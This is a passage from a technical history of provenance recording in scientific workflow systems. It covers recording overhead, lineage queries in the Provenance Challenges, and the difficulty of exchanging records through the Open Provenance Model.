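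These figures measure the resources HyProv used, not how much it slowed the workflow, and they exclude the monitoring databases it depends on. HyProv's graph also links tasks to each other and to the machines they ran on, whereas Kepler's record of Word Count linked individual data items. Bountris and colleagues did not compare HyProv with other systems. The figures of 150% in 2011 and 0.06 cores in 2025 therefore do not show that recording the same lineage came to need that much less time or computing power.

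### Records larger than the data

The size of a record depends on the number of events in the run and on whether the recorder copies the data or only points to it. The PASS team's entry for the second Provenance Challenge showed how much the number of events can matter. Compiling the AIR programs produced nearly 100 times as much provenance as running the brain-atlas workflow with them, and compiling GNU awk, a text-processing tool, produced ten times as much as compiling AIR. The team suspected that scientific workflows would also grow large once software began generating parts of them automatically.

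Developers often reported storage as a ratio of record to data, which depends heavily on what they counted as data. The figures from Crawl and colleagues and from Souza and colleagues give the following ratios:

| Workflow | Data counted | Size of data | Size of record | Record as a share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Count in Kepler | text files | 300 MB | 1,494 MB | 498% |
| BLAST in Kepler | new sequences only | 2.6 MB | 3.2 MB | 123% |
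| BLAST in Kepler | reference database | 20 GB | 3.2 MB | 0.02% |
| Seismic data with ProvLake | raw files | 5 TB | 4.5 GB | 0.09% |

The two rows for BLAST describe the same record. Word Count has a large record because Kepler stored millions of links as well as the values passed between steps. It was large even though Crawl and colleagues compressed the values, removed duplicates and designed short identifiers. ProvLake's record is small because it holds references to the seismic files and a selection of values from them. MiMI, an online protein database, also had a ratio above 100%, with 270 megabytes of data and 6 gigabytes of provenance, about 22 times as much.

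The storage format could matter as much as the choice of what to record. For 16 simultaneous storm-forecast workflows, PReServ used 8 gigabytes and Karma used 700 megabytes. At 20 workflows, PReServ filled the disk and the test stopped. PReServ stored documents to which users could add whatever they liked, while Karma stored a fixed set of entries in a relational database.

These volumes were usually manageable for a single run. The largest Word Count record, about 1.5 gigabytes without its indexes, would have fitted in the 24 gigabytes of memory of one machine in the cluster. But a useful store keeps growing. PASS has to keep the provenance of a deleted file because a surviving file may have been derived from it. After a test that created and then deleted 2,500 small files, an ordinary file system used 24 kilobytes and PASS used 3,486. The PASS team wanted to keep information about old runs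 indefinitely and expected searches to slow as it accumulated.

Taverna's developers chose a default that avoided this growth. According to the Apache Taverna documentation, version 2.5 of the workbench recorded provenance by default but held it in memory. To keep the records after closing the program, a scientist had to either export each run by hand beforehand or switch off in-memory storage in the data and provenance preferences, which the documentation warned "may slow down executions of some workflows". The default suited someone debugging a workflow that afternoon, but a scientist who returned six months later to check a figure for a paper would have found no record unless they had exported the run or changed the setting in advance.

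### The work of people

The engine does not record what happens inside a black-box step, so someone has to supply that information by annotating the step or by instrumenting it, that is, inserting code that reports events to the recorder.

PReServ offered developers three ways to connect a program to its store, and the easiest recorded the least. They could write their own messages to the store, which worked in any programming language but took the most effort. They could use a Java library that composed the messages, though they still had to write code specifying what to record and when. If the program already used a web-service package called Axis, they could add a component that automatically copied all the program's messages without any change to the program. However, this component did not directly support recording a step's internal state or the relationships between data items, which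 Groth and colleagues considered essential to documenting a process.

Karma's developers automated part of the work. Software generated the wrappers that turned weather programs into services and inserted the recording code at the same time, but the providers of those programs still had to instrument them by hand. *Karma2*, a later chapter by Simmhan, Plale and Gannon, describes a design intended to minimise both the slowdown and the changes that service authors had to make.

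Choosing what to record also takes time. The ProvLake method begins with meetings in which scientists, developers and provenance specialists list the questions they expect to ask. Developers then find where the relevant data appear in the code and insert calls there. In one published example, four of the 11 lines of code are for ProvLake, placed around a single call that imports a seismic file. The teams repeat this process for each workflow and then work out how each pair of workflows connects. The seismic project had four workflows, and so six pairs. When somebody thinks of a new question, the teams revise the specification.

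Instrumentation also needs maintenance. Carata and colleagues point out that developers must update the recording calls whenever they change the program, or the system will probably record invalid provenance. The annotations that Missier and colleagues proposed for Taverna need maintenance too, since they may become wrong when a service changes.

None of the performance studies of Kepler, PReServ, Karma or ProvLake reports how many hours the instrumentation took. If we assume half an hour to annotate each program, the five programs in the brain-atlas workflow would take two and a half hours. Over 100 runs of the unchanged workflow, that is 90 seconds of a person's time per run, compared with the 1.11 seconds of computer time calculated above. The labour per run is far higher if a scientist runs the workflow once, changes two programs and runs it again. Exploratory workflows often change in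 this way, and scientists have little reason to annotate a step they may soon remove.

### How far cost explains disuse

Slower runs do little to explain why scientists rarely used lineage. Seltzer forecast that recording would become almost unnoticeable, and this was already nearly true for workflows with steps of ten seconds or more. Souza and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that most tasks in computational science last over a minute. In very short steps, recording can add a huge percentage to the running time, but the delay is too small to bother anyone. Scientists did, however, have a good reason to switch off recording for jobs like Word Count, where it lengthened a run from 20 minutes to 50.

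Default storage settings probably mattered more than the price of disks. A Taverna user could have accepted the overhead of recording at every run and still have had no records to consult later. This would explain some missing records, but not why scientists ignored records they did have.

Of the three costs, labour is the most persuasive explanation for why lineage was rarely used, because automation reduced the work only by recording less information. Without annotation or instrumentation, a scientist could get a complete list of steps and files with little effort, but often could not tell which gene had produced which sequence. Better records required work from people who might never need them, which can explain why there were few detailed records and why many others were vague.

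All of this overhead, however, comes before anyone queries the record. A VisTrails user whose log had slowed the run by 1% could not recover that time by leaving the log unread. Whether scientists consulted a record depended on how hard it was to get an answer from it and whether the answer was worth having.

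## How a question about lineage was answered

To answer a question about lineage, a program searched the run record for the steps and data behind a result. The search was simple, but writing the question in a form the program could run took more effort, because the user had to know how the recorder had named and stored everything.

### Following the links backwards

The search follows the links of the lineage graph, which go from each data item to the step that wrote it ("generated by") and from each step to the items it read ("used"). Starting with one data item on a list, the program proceeds as follows:

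1. Take an item off the list and follow its "generated by" link to a step. If it has no such link, it is an original input and needs no further work.
2. Follow the "used" links from that step, and add to the list every item that has not come up before.
3. Repeat until the list is empty.

Everything found along the way is the lineage. Mathematicians call the full set of direct and indirect connections the transitive closure of the direct ones. For the Atlas X Graphic, if the program handles each generation of items together, the search takes six rounds:

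| Round | Items looked up | Steps found | New data items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Atlas X Graphic | convert | 1 slice |
| 2 | 1 slice | slicer | atlas image and header |
| 3 | atlas image and header | softmean | 8 resliced files |
| 4 | 8 resliced files | 4 reslice steps | 4 sets of warp parameters |
| 5 | 4 sets of warp parameters | 4 align_warp steps | 10 original files |
| 6 | 10 original files | none | none |

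Checking for items already visited matters because paths in the graph divide and rejoin. Softmean wrote both the atlas image and its header, so a program without the check would go through softmean's eight inputs twice. It would reach the reference image 16 times and list 99 earlier items instead of 25. Each further fork of this kind multiplies the repetition.

A user who only wants the history from the averaging onwards can stop the search at softmean. The program includes softmean in the answer but does not follow its "used" links. That leaves three steps (convert, slicer and softmean) and three earlier data items (the slice and the two atlas files). In PASS, the Harvard recorder, the user does this by naming softmean as an "anchor". Holland and colleagues found that the output was still large, because the anchor did not remove the history of the programs used in the remaining steps.

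### Nine questions for sixteen teams

The first Provenance Challenge, in 2006, tested how well existing systems could answer such questions. Each of the 16 teams posted its version of the brain-atlas workflow, its run record and its answers to nine questions on a shared website. For each question, the team also stated whether its system could answer it, could not yet answer it, or treated it as irrelevant. Moreau and colleagues chose the questions from their own experience of how people query provenance systems:

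| No. | What to find | Information needed besides the links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything that led to the Atlas X Graphic | none |
| 2 | The same, without anything before softmean | none |
| 3 | Stages 3, 4 and 5 of the same process | none, if the record has stages |
| 4 | Executions of align_warp with "-m 12" on a Monday | settings and dates |
| 5 | Atlas graphics from runs in which an anatomy header had a global maximum of 4095 | contents of data files |
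| 6 | Averaged images from scans warped with "-m 12" | settings |
| 7 | Differences between two runs, the second with two other programs in place of convert | a second run |
| 8 | Outputs of align_warp whose inputs have the annotation "center=UChicago" | user annotations |
| 9 | Graphics with the annotation speech, visual or audio, and their other annotations | user annotations |

In *Choosing a Data Model and Query Language for Provenance*, Holland, Braun and colleagues (2008) counted seven of the nine questions as being about paths through the graph. The two exceptions are presumably questions 4 and 9, which pick out steps or files by their properties. In PASS, question 4 needed only a filter on the program's name, its command and the date.

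Question 6 combines a filter with a search. The PASS team looked for executions of align_warp with the right setting, then followed the links forward to softmean and listed the image files that softmean had written. Their query tool could run only one graph search at a time, so they ran it three times and passed each result to the next search. They noted that starting from softmean and searching backwards for align_warp would also have worked.

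Question 5 depends on the global maximum, a number stored in a header file rather than in the graph or the settings. The organisers suggested extracting it with scanheader, a utility that came with the imaging programs. A system that stored only file names and links therefore needed the original files as well as its record to answer the question.

According to Moreau and colleagues, most teams could tackle every question, including those about annotations, although some did not regard annotations as provenance. The organisers also reported that participants found some questions ambiguous, and that it was unclear whether the teams' answers were the same or equivalent.

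The answers to question 1 clearly differed, since PASS returned thousands of objects that a file-level graph leaves out. Both answers are reasonable because the question did not specify a level of detail. Question 7 explicitly left that choice to each team.

Question 6 has a less obvious ambiguity. It first describes averaged images whose input scans went through align_warp with "-m 12", which suggests that all four scans did. It then restates the condition as an align_warp step with that setting somewhere before softmean, which a single scan would satisfy. All four align_warp steps in the Challenge workflow had the setting, so both readings produce the same atlas image, and two teams could have agreed on the answer even though their queries tested different conditions. The fact that sixteen teams attempted the nine questions is good evidence that the systems could search their own records,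 but much weaker evidence that the answers were right.

Participants at the closing workshop wanted a wider range of questions. In October 2006 Simon Miles, one of the organisers, drafted some on the Provenance Challenge's *New Provenance Queries* page, and several of them show where a backward search runs out:

- Five years after the run, the imaging programs and their file formats have changed, and the person who ran the workflow has left research to become a farmer. Somebody wants to know who that person was and which version of the programs can still read the headers.
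- Four earlier workflows produced the brain scans, and somebody wants the configuration files used in those runs included in the lineage of the picture.
- Another workflow accidentally alters the first set of warp parameters after align_warp has written it and before reslice reads it.
- The disk fills up while softmean is running, which leaves an empty atlas image, and somebody wants to know why it is empty.

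An engine that records only its own steps would still link reslice to align_warp and miss the accidental change. The empty atlas image came from the same steps and files as a good one would, so a search would return them all without showing why the image is empty, unless the recorder had also logged the disk error. Miles's proposal to view the workflow at two levels of detail is easier to carry out. If align_warp, reslice and softmean count as one step called "average", the Atlas X Graphic comes from three steps instead of 11, provided somebody has told the system which steps belong together.

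### Writing the search in a database language

Most systems kept their run records in an existing type of database and relied on its query language. Holland, Braun and colleagues argued that none of the three common choices suited lineage.

A relational database, which users query in SQL, stores a graph as a table of links with one row for each parent-child pair. If the links connect data items directly, a single lookup finds the slice behind the Atlas X Graphic. To find the atlas files behind the slice, the query must join the table to itself, matching the parent in one row to the child in another. Reaching the original scans takes four such joins. In a longer workflow, the same query would stop short of the original inputs without warning.

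Since 1999, standard SQL has had a way to repeat the join until no new rows appear, but Holland and colleagues describe it as complex and awkward. Two teams in the first Challenge, REDUX and ZOOM, relied on relational databases. REDUX had to build a special tool for repeated searches. ZOOM used its database's own version of the repeated join and could not answer question 7, which requires comparing two sets of paths. Archer and Delcambre, in *A Conceptual Model and Predicate Language for Data Selection and Projection*, also call relational queries over provenance complex and error-prone, partly because databases usually mix the provenance with the application's own data.

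XML, a text format that nests items inside one another, has a query language with built-in support for paths. But nesting produces a tree, in which every item has only one parent, so the brain-atlas graph would have to repeat softmean's inputs under both atlas files, and so on down to the 99 entries counted above. The Challenge teams that used XML all stored each item once instead and connected the items by cross-references. The path language cannot follow cross-references, so these teams wrote their own search code.

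RDF, the web standard for storing data as triples, represents graphs naturally, but in 2008 its query language, SPARQL, could not follow a path of unknown length. A user had to spell out each link or avoid the search by naming both ends of the path. The W3C added support for paths of arbitrary length to SPARQL in 2013.

Holland and colleagues proposed a language, PQL, in which a user describes a path as a pattern of links and can compare paths. They had shadowed several computational scientists, who often wanted to find groups of files processed in the same way, a comparison that the common languages made difficult. They were arguing for their own design, though, and wrote that they would learn only through further use whether they had missed something fundamental.

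Another approach was to keep SQL but hide it from the user. In *MTCProv*, Gadelha, Wilde and colleagues describe a query system for Swift, a language for running large numbers of scientific programs in parallel. They had found during the third Challenge that SQL queries needed joins more complex than most scientists had the time or will to master. Their system's "ancestors" function contains the repeated join, so the user supplies an identifier and receives everything that came before it. The system also works out which tables to join. To find the runs that read or wrote a particular file, a user writes a two-line query, which the system translates into SQL that joins five tables and the output of a function.

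This made it practical to combine lineage with other information. For example, Gadelha and colleagues added up the running time of every program behind a result in a protein-modelling study. The total of 690,449 seconds, or about eight days, is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without parallel computing. The user still had to supply an identifier such as "dataset:20100618-0402-ia0bqb73:72000045". The simpler language was also less powerful than SQL, because users could no longer explicitly join a table to itself.

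### Which files contributed to a detection?

A query from the third Provenance Challenge, in 2009, shows how much its author had to know. The exercise used a workflow from Pan-STARRS, a project that surveys the sky repeatedly, partly to find moving objects that might hit the Earth. The workflow loads CSV files, which are plain-text tables, into a database. Simmhan, Groth and Moreau (2011), in *The third provenance challenge on using the open provenance model for interoperability*, report that 14 teams took part. The challenge was mainly meant to test the exchange of records between systems, but each team also queried its own records.

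The first question was which CSV files had contributed to a given detection, that is, to one observation of an object in an image. The Kepler team's answer is on the Provenance Challenge's *SDSC* page, named after the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The team had saved its run record as an XML document and wrote the query in XQuery, the XML query language, with the help of a library of search functions that it had written itself. The query has three parts:

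1. The function `getArtifactIdsThatContainsValue` looks for a data item whose stored value contains the text "261887437030025141", the number of the detection.
2. The function `getImmediateAncestorUseds` goes back to the step that produced this item and collects the links to everything the step had read.
3. A filter keeps the input with the role "FileEntry", a label for the part that the input played in the step, and returns its value.

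The first part would have found nothing in an ordinary run record. The step that loads the data, LoadCSVFileIntoTable, has the database import a file directly, so the detections never pass through Kepler. The team had not instrumented the database, so it gave the step an extra output, called "Detections", which sends the imported values back through the workflow for Kepler to record. The team could do this because it knew the question before it ran the workflow. An astronomer who thought of the question after an ordinary run would have had no detection number in the record to search for.

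The author also had to know that "FileEntry" was the right role and that Kepler had stored the detection values in a form that a text search could match. The astronomer's question contains none of this information. The search itself is small by comparison, going back one link to a step and one more to its input.

The query returned a composite record with six fields: a checksum, the names of 41 columns, the path of the CSV file, the path of its header file, a count of 20 rows and the name of the target table. A person can read the CSV file's path in the output, but the query could not extract it because the software had no way to refer to one part of a composite item. Another program would have needed extra code to get the file name.

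Other teams answered the question differently. A team at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute wrote a SPARQL query, posted on the Provenance Challenge site, that starts from the identifier "DBEntryP2Detection_0_ForIter3". To write it, the author already had to know which pass through the workflow's loop had loaded the detection table. The query returned one CSV file, while the output of a team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, on the same site, lists three.

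The organisers would have accepted either of the sample answers on their Provenance Challenge question page. The "basic" answer is the file with the detection, and the "advanced" one adds two more files. The row for the detection refers to a row about the image, which refers to a row about the telescope frame, and each row came from a different file. These references are part of the astronomical data, so a program that only follows the links between steps and files would not find them.

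Another of the third Challenge's questions was which executions were "strictly necessary" for the image table to contain a particular value. The answers to it show the gap between lineage and causation that Halpern had described. The organisers' sample answer has four executions: reading the list of files, creating the database, reading the column names of the image file and loading that file. It leaves out the checks because they do not change any data. The Kepler query returned all 13 steps behind the file entry for the image table. Ten are checks, stop conditions or steps that merely pass data along. The other three are in the sample answer, but the loading step is missing because the search started from the input to that step. Somebody who knew the workflow well enough to correct the list by hand would hardly have needed the query.

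### Making the search faster

Search time depends mostly on how much of the record the program must read to find each link. PASS organised its database by child, so it could quickly look up what a file had come from. Its developers designed an index for the opposite direction but never built it, so PASS had to scan the whole database to find which pictures came from a given header, as question 5 required.

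One way to avoid a long search is to compute the full lineage of every item in advance and store it. The brain-atlas workflow has 49 direct connections between data items, and storing the indirect ones as well brings the total to 247. The growth is much worse in long chains. A chain of 1,000 items has 999 direct connections and 499,500 in total.

The workflow description can also narrow the search. If 100 genes pass one at a time through several Taverna steps, a program can infer from the description that the 37th result came from the 37th gene, and look up that gene without reading the records of the steps in between. Missier, Norman Paton and Khalid Belhajjame developed a query method for Taverna based on this idea. The method needs the description as it was when the workflow ran, which is another reason to store a fixed copy with each run.

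For a long time, developers had no common test for comparing the speed of such methods. Chebotko, De Hoyos and colleagues point out in *UTPB* that the Provenance Challenges did not test how systems handle large amounts of data. Their benchmark generates run records of any size by copying templates and varying the values. The 27 templates cover three example workflows (a database experiment, jeans manufacturing and making French press coffee), each with three kinds of run in three formats. The benchmark also has 27 test queries and measures loading time, storage space, response time, and whether each answer is correct and complete.

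Checking answers against a reference would have filled the gap that the organisers of the first Challenge had identified. But systems had no common programming interface, so Chebotko and colleagues could not supply software to run the tests. Anyone using the benchmark had to write a separate program for each system. The team published the design without results for any system, and warned that SQL, XQuery and SPARQL might not express all the queries. Even listing all data items with their values took two graph patterns and one optional clause in one RDF format, but six patterns and two optional clauses in another.

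By 2018 researchers were testing searches on much larger graphs. Rajmohan, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Processing Workflow Provenance Queries on SPARK*, used Spark, a system that spreads data over a cluster, with eight machines. Their run record came from an IBM workflow that extracts figures from company filings, and it contained 4.6 million values and 6.4 million links for 532 documents. Spark has no index for finding a value's parents, so a plain backward search has to scan part of the data again for each generation of ancestors.

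The first improvement was to divide the graph into components, groups of items that have no links to other groups. All of an item's ancestors are in its own component, so the program can ignore the rest. This works well when runs share no items. But if a laboratory ran the brain-atlas workflow 100 times with different scans and the same reference scan, the reference scan would join all 100 runs into a single component. The IBM graph had three very large components, the largest with 1.2 million values.

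Rajmohan and colleagues therefore used the workflow description to divide these components into smaller sets, and stored a short list of which sets contributed to which others. To answer a question, the program first checked this list and then searched only the relevant sets. For one value, this reduced the number of links to search from 2.7 million to 4,177.

They made larger graphs by copying the original up to 48 times. These are the average times for items with 5,000 to 10,000 ancestors:

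| Method | 10 million nodes and links, in memory | 500 million, in memory | 500 million, on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backward search | 2.7 seconds | 20 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Search within the component | 2.5 seconds | 9.1 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Search within the relevant sets | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 17 seconds |

The large graphs consist of copies, so their lineages are no longer than those in the small one. The test shows that the program can find a lineage of moderate size in a huge store, but not how it would perform on a lineage of millions of items. The fastest method also needed 50 minutes to prepare the largest graph. It saved 17.8 seconds per question with the data in memory, so the cluster would have to answer about 170 questions to make up for the preparation time, or about 36 with the data on disk.

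The IBM system found ancestors quickly, but it recorded only coarse lineage for black-box steps, so some of those ancestors may have had no influence on the result.

For most laboratories, the plain search would have been fast enough. It took 20 seconds to search 500 million nodes and links, which in the IBM format would hold more than six million runs of the brain-atlas workflow. A scientist would have needed far longer to find out that the right input had the role "FileEntry".

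## How records were exchanged between systems, and where that failed

A result's lineage can run through several laboratories. Suppose one group aligns brain scans in Taverna, another averages them in Kepler, and a third draws pictures of the average with a script on a computer that runs PASS. Each system records only its own part, so anyone who wants to trace a picture back to the original scans has to join three records. Provenance researchers worked on this problem from 2006 until the W3C published a standard in 2013. They found it fairly easy to translate one system's format into another's, but much harder to get software to recognise that two records referred to the same file.

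### The brain atlas in three parts

Thirteen teams responded to the second Provenance Challenge, which ran from December 2006 to June 2007. According to the Provenance Challenge specification, the organisers split the brain-atlas workflow into three parts: align_warp and reslice in Part 1, softmean in Part 2, and slicer and convert in Part 3. Each team published a separate record of each part. It then downloaded parts that other teams had recorded, combined them into a complete record, and queried that record with the nine questions from the first Challenge, as if its own system had recorded everything.

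Eight resliced files cross the first cut and two atlas files cross the second, so the software has to make ten matches to join the parts. For example, it has to match the third resliced image written by reslice in one team's record with the third image read by softmean in another's. If it fails to match the two atlas files, a backward search from the Atlas X Graphic finds only convert and slicer, two of the 11 steps it should find.

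The organisers had considered running the three parts in sequence on different systems, but decided that this would mainly test the workflow engines, so the teams did not have to pass files to each other. When a team joined Harvard's record of Part 1 to Southampton's record of Part 2, the combined record described a run that had never happened, because Southampton's softmean had not read Harvard's images.

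The exercise closed with a workshop in Monterey, California. According to the Provenance Challenge summary of the discussion, teams had achieved interoperability "fairly straightforwardly" and had needed to contact each other mainly about bugs in their data. Some systems recorded the connections between steps, and others recorded the dependencies between data items. Participants had expected this difference to cause trouble, but each kind of record contained enough of the other kind of information to make translation easy. However, the summary also lists naming as a problem that came up throughout the presentations, and the teams' own reports show that it was serious.

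### Why PASS could not join MINDSWAP's records

The PASS team at Harvard wrote converters for PASOA, the University of Southampton project behind the PReServ store, and for MINDSWAP, from a semantic web research group at the University of Maryland. The team reported on its Provenance Challenge page that it joined PASS and PASOA records in both orders, PASS–PASOA–PASS and PASOA–PASS–PASOA. It could join the three parts of MINDSWAP's records to each other, but not to records from other systems.

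Each team had recorded two runs, the original and a modified one with different programs in place of convert. The PASS team's software combined the records in two stages:

1. Within each run, it joined the three parts wherever two objects had the same short file name, such as resliced3.img.
2. It then joined the two runs wherever two objects had the same full path. This connected items that both runs had used, such as the original scans, and kept apart the files that each run had made for itself.

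The first stage worked with PASOA because its records contained the file names that the organisers had given to their sample data. MINDSWAP had taken its names from the workflow diagram instead. It called the header of the averaged image "AtlasHeader", which software looking for equal names would not match to "atlas.hdr". That name was also mixed with other text that was awkward to remove, and all three final pictures were named "Graphic".

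A person can see that those two names refer to the same file, and could have typed out the ten pairs in a few minutes. The PASS team refused to because it considered a hand-made list "cheating". This was reasonable, since a list for the brain atlas is useless for the next workflow, and nobody could write one for a store with thousands of files.

The team also considered identifying files by their place in the graph instead of by name, but expected such a search to be slow and unreliable in a large database. The search would also be unable to distinguish files with identical connections, such as atlas.img and atlas.hdr. Softmean writes both files, and the same three slicer steps read both.

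With PASOA, the second stage caused the opposite error, a false match. PASOA identified data by web addresses but used the same ones in both runs, so the software treated files from different runs as the same file. When the team asked for the history of the Atlas X Graphic in the PASOA–PASS–PASOA combination, the answer mixed steps from the two runs. A false match can be harder for a user to notice than a missed one because the lineage looks complete instead of having a gap. The team thought this error would be easy to fix, though it did not yet know how.

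PASOA's modified run caused another mix-up. It made a JPEG picture and then converted it to GIF, the format of the original run's picture (Miles, 2006, *Second Provenance Challenge Template*). The PASS team had planned to tell the runs apart by their output file names, so its first query returned the ancestry of both pictures.

Even the successful joins depended on the example being simple. PASS normally identifies files by serial number, because users rename files and reuse old names. The team could use file names only because the brain-atlas workflow never renames or overwrites anything.

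Most other problems were minor. PASOA gave times in milliseconds where PASS expected seconds, and MINDSWAP recorded the setting "-m 12" as "-m -12". Missing annotations mattered more, because PASOA and MINDSWAP did not supply the ones needed for questions 8 and 9, so both questions returned nothing whenever Part 1 came from either system. A user who gets an empty answer cannot tell whether no scan had the annotation or the other system left it out.

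The PASS team agreed with the workshop that conversion was fairly easy, but called naming "a serious problem" that any standard for exchange would have to address. It also found the Challenge's way of joining records unnatural. In practice, it expected a scientist to import a file together with its history, process it further, and then query both histories. The scientist's system would at least have the actual file and could name it on arrival. The workshop participants likewise suspected that the exercise had made naming look harder than it was, because some names may be transferred along with the files when systems really exchange them.

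Two other teams avoided the problem in different ways. Golbeck reports in *Second Provenance Challenge Template* that MINDSWAP imported PASS's records and answered every question over them. MINDSWAP apparently queried PASS's records alone, so it didn't have to match records from different systems. The VisTrails team describes on its Provenance Challenge page how it joined records of Part 1 from Taverna, Part 2 from Southampton and Part 3 from VisTrails. It left each record in its original format and wrote a wrapper that translated questions into the query language for each. The team could trace the Atlas X Graphic's history through all three records only because it had matched each part's outputs to the next part's inputs by hand.

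### Seven systems in 343 combinations

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois attempted the largest integration. In *National Center for Supercomputing Applications*, Futrelle and Myers describe translating seven systems' records into a model with only two kinds of thing, steps and datasets, and two main links, "step has input" and "step has output". With seven choices for each of three parts, there were 343 possible combinations.

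They wanted a method that would work on any workflow, so they tried to keep knowledge of the brain atlas out of the translation. Several systems made this difficult:

- VisTrails used the word "module" for steps, for some data, and for lists that merely grouped other items. Futrelle and Myers treated every module as a step, which they knew was wrong. This produced a connected graph with many extra steps.
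- CESNET, a Czech team, did not clearly distinguish an image from its header, so only half of the expected files appeared at the cuts.
- Karma and MINDSWAP labelled their links with terms made for this workflow, such as "hasInputSlice". The translator had to be told that this was a kind of input.

Joining the parts required knowledge of the workflow in any case. Futrelle and Myers went through each team's record by hand and matched the files at the boundaries between parts to the organisers' names for them. For example, they identified the item Karma called "urn:leadproject-org:data:490eec0c-78df-41c0-8722-15f05d259536" as Resliced Image 4. They could usually read the image number from a nearby label. MINDSWAP's records had no such label, so they followed the links back to align_warp, where the input was called "challenge/anatomy3.img". This approach, which the PASS team had refused to take,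 allowed them to join MINDSWAP's records to the others.

Matching each team's ten files to the organisers' names took about 70 statements for the seven teams, while matching every pair of teams directly would have taken 210 (ten for each of 21 pairs). But matching to shared names required a common description of the workflow, which the organisers had written in advance and which two laboratories that happen to share a file don't have.

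All 343 combinations formed connected graphs. After also matching the steps by hand, Futrelle and Myers ran the first question on each graph and checked that the answer included the 11 steps behind the Atlas X Graphic and left out the other four. This was a good test of the translated links within each part but a weaker test of joining the parts, since people had already supplied the matches.

They did not get to the other eight questions. In the slides for the workshop, Futrelle, in *Provenance Challenge 2*, explains that identifiers were hard to find in the XML records and that checking the matches took a long time. The slides also list the amount of code that each translation needed:

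| System | Java code | XSLT code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDG (a Kepler recorder) | 2,511 | none | 2,511 |
| MyGrid (Taverna) | 3,627 | none | 3,627 |
| CESNET | 1,226 | 3,875 | 5,101 |
| VisTrails | 1,338 | 4,338 | 5,676 |
| ES3 | 583 | 5,226 | 5,809 |
| MINDSWAP | 6,397 | none | 6,397 |
| Karma | 611 | 8,261 | 8,872 |

XSLT is a language for transforming XML documents. Futrelle gives the unit only as "B", which almost certainly stands for bytes, because SDG needed little more than three pairs of equivalent terms and one rule, and those could hardly have taken 2,511 lines. If so, the code for all seven systems totals about 38 kilobytes, and even Karma's would fit on a few printed pages.

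These figures help reconcile the workshop's verdict with the teams' complaints. A competent programmer could write a short program to translate a record, then reuse that program for other runs of the same workflow. Matching the names required little or no code but a lot of human attention, and it would have to be redone for every new combination of workflows.

### The Open Provenance Model

The teams had found that their records had much the same structure, and several participants began turning it into a shared model. They published a first version of the Open Provenance Model, or OPM, in December 2007. Its main requirement, as Moreau, Plale and colleagues (2008) state in *The Open Provenance Model (v1.01)*, was to let systems exchange provenance through a compatibility layer. For thirteen systems to read each other's records directly, programmers would have to write 13 × 12 = 156 translators.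 A shared model reduces this to 26, because each system needs only one program for export and one for import.

OPM has three kinds of node, and two of its five kinds of link do most of the work:

| Term in OPM | Meaning | Example in the brain atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | a piece of data or other object in a fixed state | atlas.img |
| Process | an action that uses artifacts or produces new ones | one execution of softmean |
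| Agent | a person or thing that controls or enables a process | the person who started the run |
| "used" | links a process to an artifact it took in | softmean used resliced3.img |
| "was generated by" | links an artifact to the process that produced it | atlas.img was generated by softmean |

The other links connect a process to the agent that controlled it, a process to the process that triggered it, and an artifact to the artifact it was derived from. All five kinds of link go from effect to cause.

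A "used" or "was generated by" link also has a role, which identifies the part the artifact played. The participants in Monterey had discussed division as an example. Without roles, the record would show that a process used 6 and 3, but not whether it had calculated 6 ÷ 3 or 3 ÷ 6.

An OPM graph describes something that has already happened. It does not include the workflow description, which was sensible for a common model because PASS and ES3 had none. OPM also did not solve the naming problem. It required every node in a graph to have a unique identifier, but gave two systems no way to find out that their different identifiers referred to the same file.

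### Taverna's invented workflows

The third Provenance Challenge, in 2009, tested OPM. The challenge page lists five goals, including finding the model's weaknesses and learning how well it suited different technologies. Fourteen teams ran the Pan-STARRS workflow. From mid-April they exported their records as OPM graphs and imported each other's, and in May they ran queries on the imported graphs. The results were due at a workshop in Amsterdam on 10 and 11 June.

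This time each team ran the whole workflow and published a complete graph, so an importing team no longer had to join parts from different systems. The exercise tested whether one system could read another's record and largely avoided the problem that stopped the PASS team in 2007.

Taverna's entry shows that a record could be difficult to read even when export went well. According to the University of Manchester page, Taverna could export the answer to any lineage query as an OPM graph, and a query about everything produced a graph of the complete run. The team still had to add some conventions of its own. For example, OPM could not represent three processes as repetitions of one step, so Taverna put the repetition number in the process's name, as in "LoadCSVFileIntoTable?it=2". Another system could read this name without interpreting the ending as a repetition number.

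Import was harder, because Taverna's query method relies on the workflow description to narrow the search, and an OPM graph does not have one. The team's solution was to have the software invent a workflow that could have produced the graph. Missier (2009), in *Provenance challenge 3 and Taverna*, calls it a "minimal plausible originating dataflow" and gives the rules:

1. Every process in the graph becomes a step.
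2. Every "used" link gives that step an input port, named after the link's role, and every "was generated by" link gives it an output port.
3. If one process generated an artifact and another used it, a link connects the output port of the first to the input port of the second.
4. The artifacts become the values that would have passed through those ports if Taverna had run the invented workflow.

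These rules would presumably turn a full graph of the brain atlas into a workflow with 15 steps, one for each execution. The Taverna version on myExperiment has only five, because Taverna repeats a step for each item in a list. The invented workflow would account for every link the rules used, but it would not match any workflow that someone had written. The rules also ignored links to agents and links recording that one process had triggered another, so that information was lost on import.

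By the time of the workshop, the Taverna team at Manchester had imported records from three other teams: the University of California, Davis, NCSA, and a joint team from Southampton and the University of Southern California. The imported graphs seemed to contain all the necessary information, but the Manchester team could not simply reuse its own queries, because there was no easy way to convert a question written for Taverna's version of the workflow into one that fitted another team's version. It did use the Davis record to answer the question about which executions were strictly necessary, and was still working on the general problem.

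Other teams also made progress with exchange. In *The Third Provenance Challenge Workshop*, a call for participation shared on the Swift-devel mailing list, the organisers reported that teams had created XML and RDF versions of OPM, run queries over exchanged data and begun to build common tools. They also expected plenty of discussion about the model itself. In *PC 3 Workshop Details*, Groth (2009) scheduled three hours on the second day for "OPM issues". After the workshop, the community opened the model to public revision, which led to version 1.1.

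### Valid records that another system could not query

Harvard and MITRE soon tried a more realistic exchange, using workflows that nobody had designed for the purpose. MITRE had its own provenance system, PLUS, which could display lineage graphs and answer questions about them. Both PLUS and PASS could import and export OPM. Braun, Seltzer and colleagues, in *Towards Query Interoperability*, describe an attempt to load PASS's records into PLUS and use its tools on them. They found that conforming to OPM was not enough, for several reasons:

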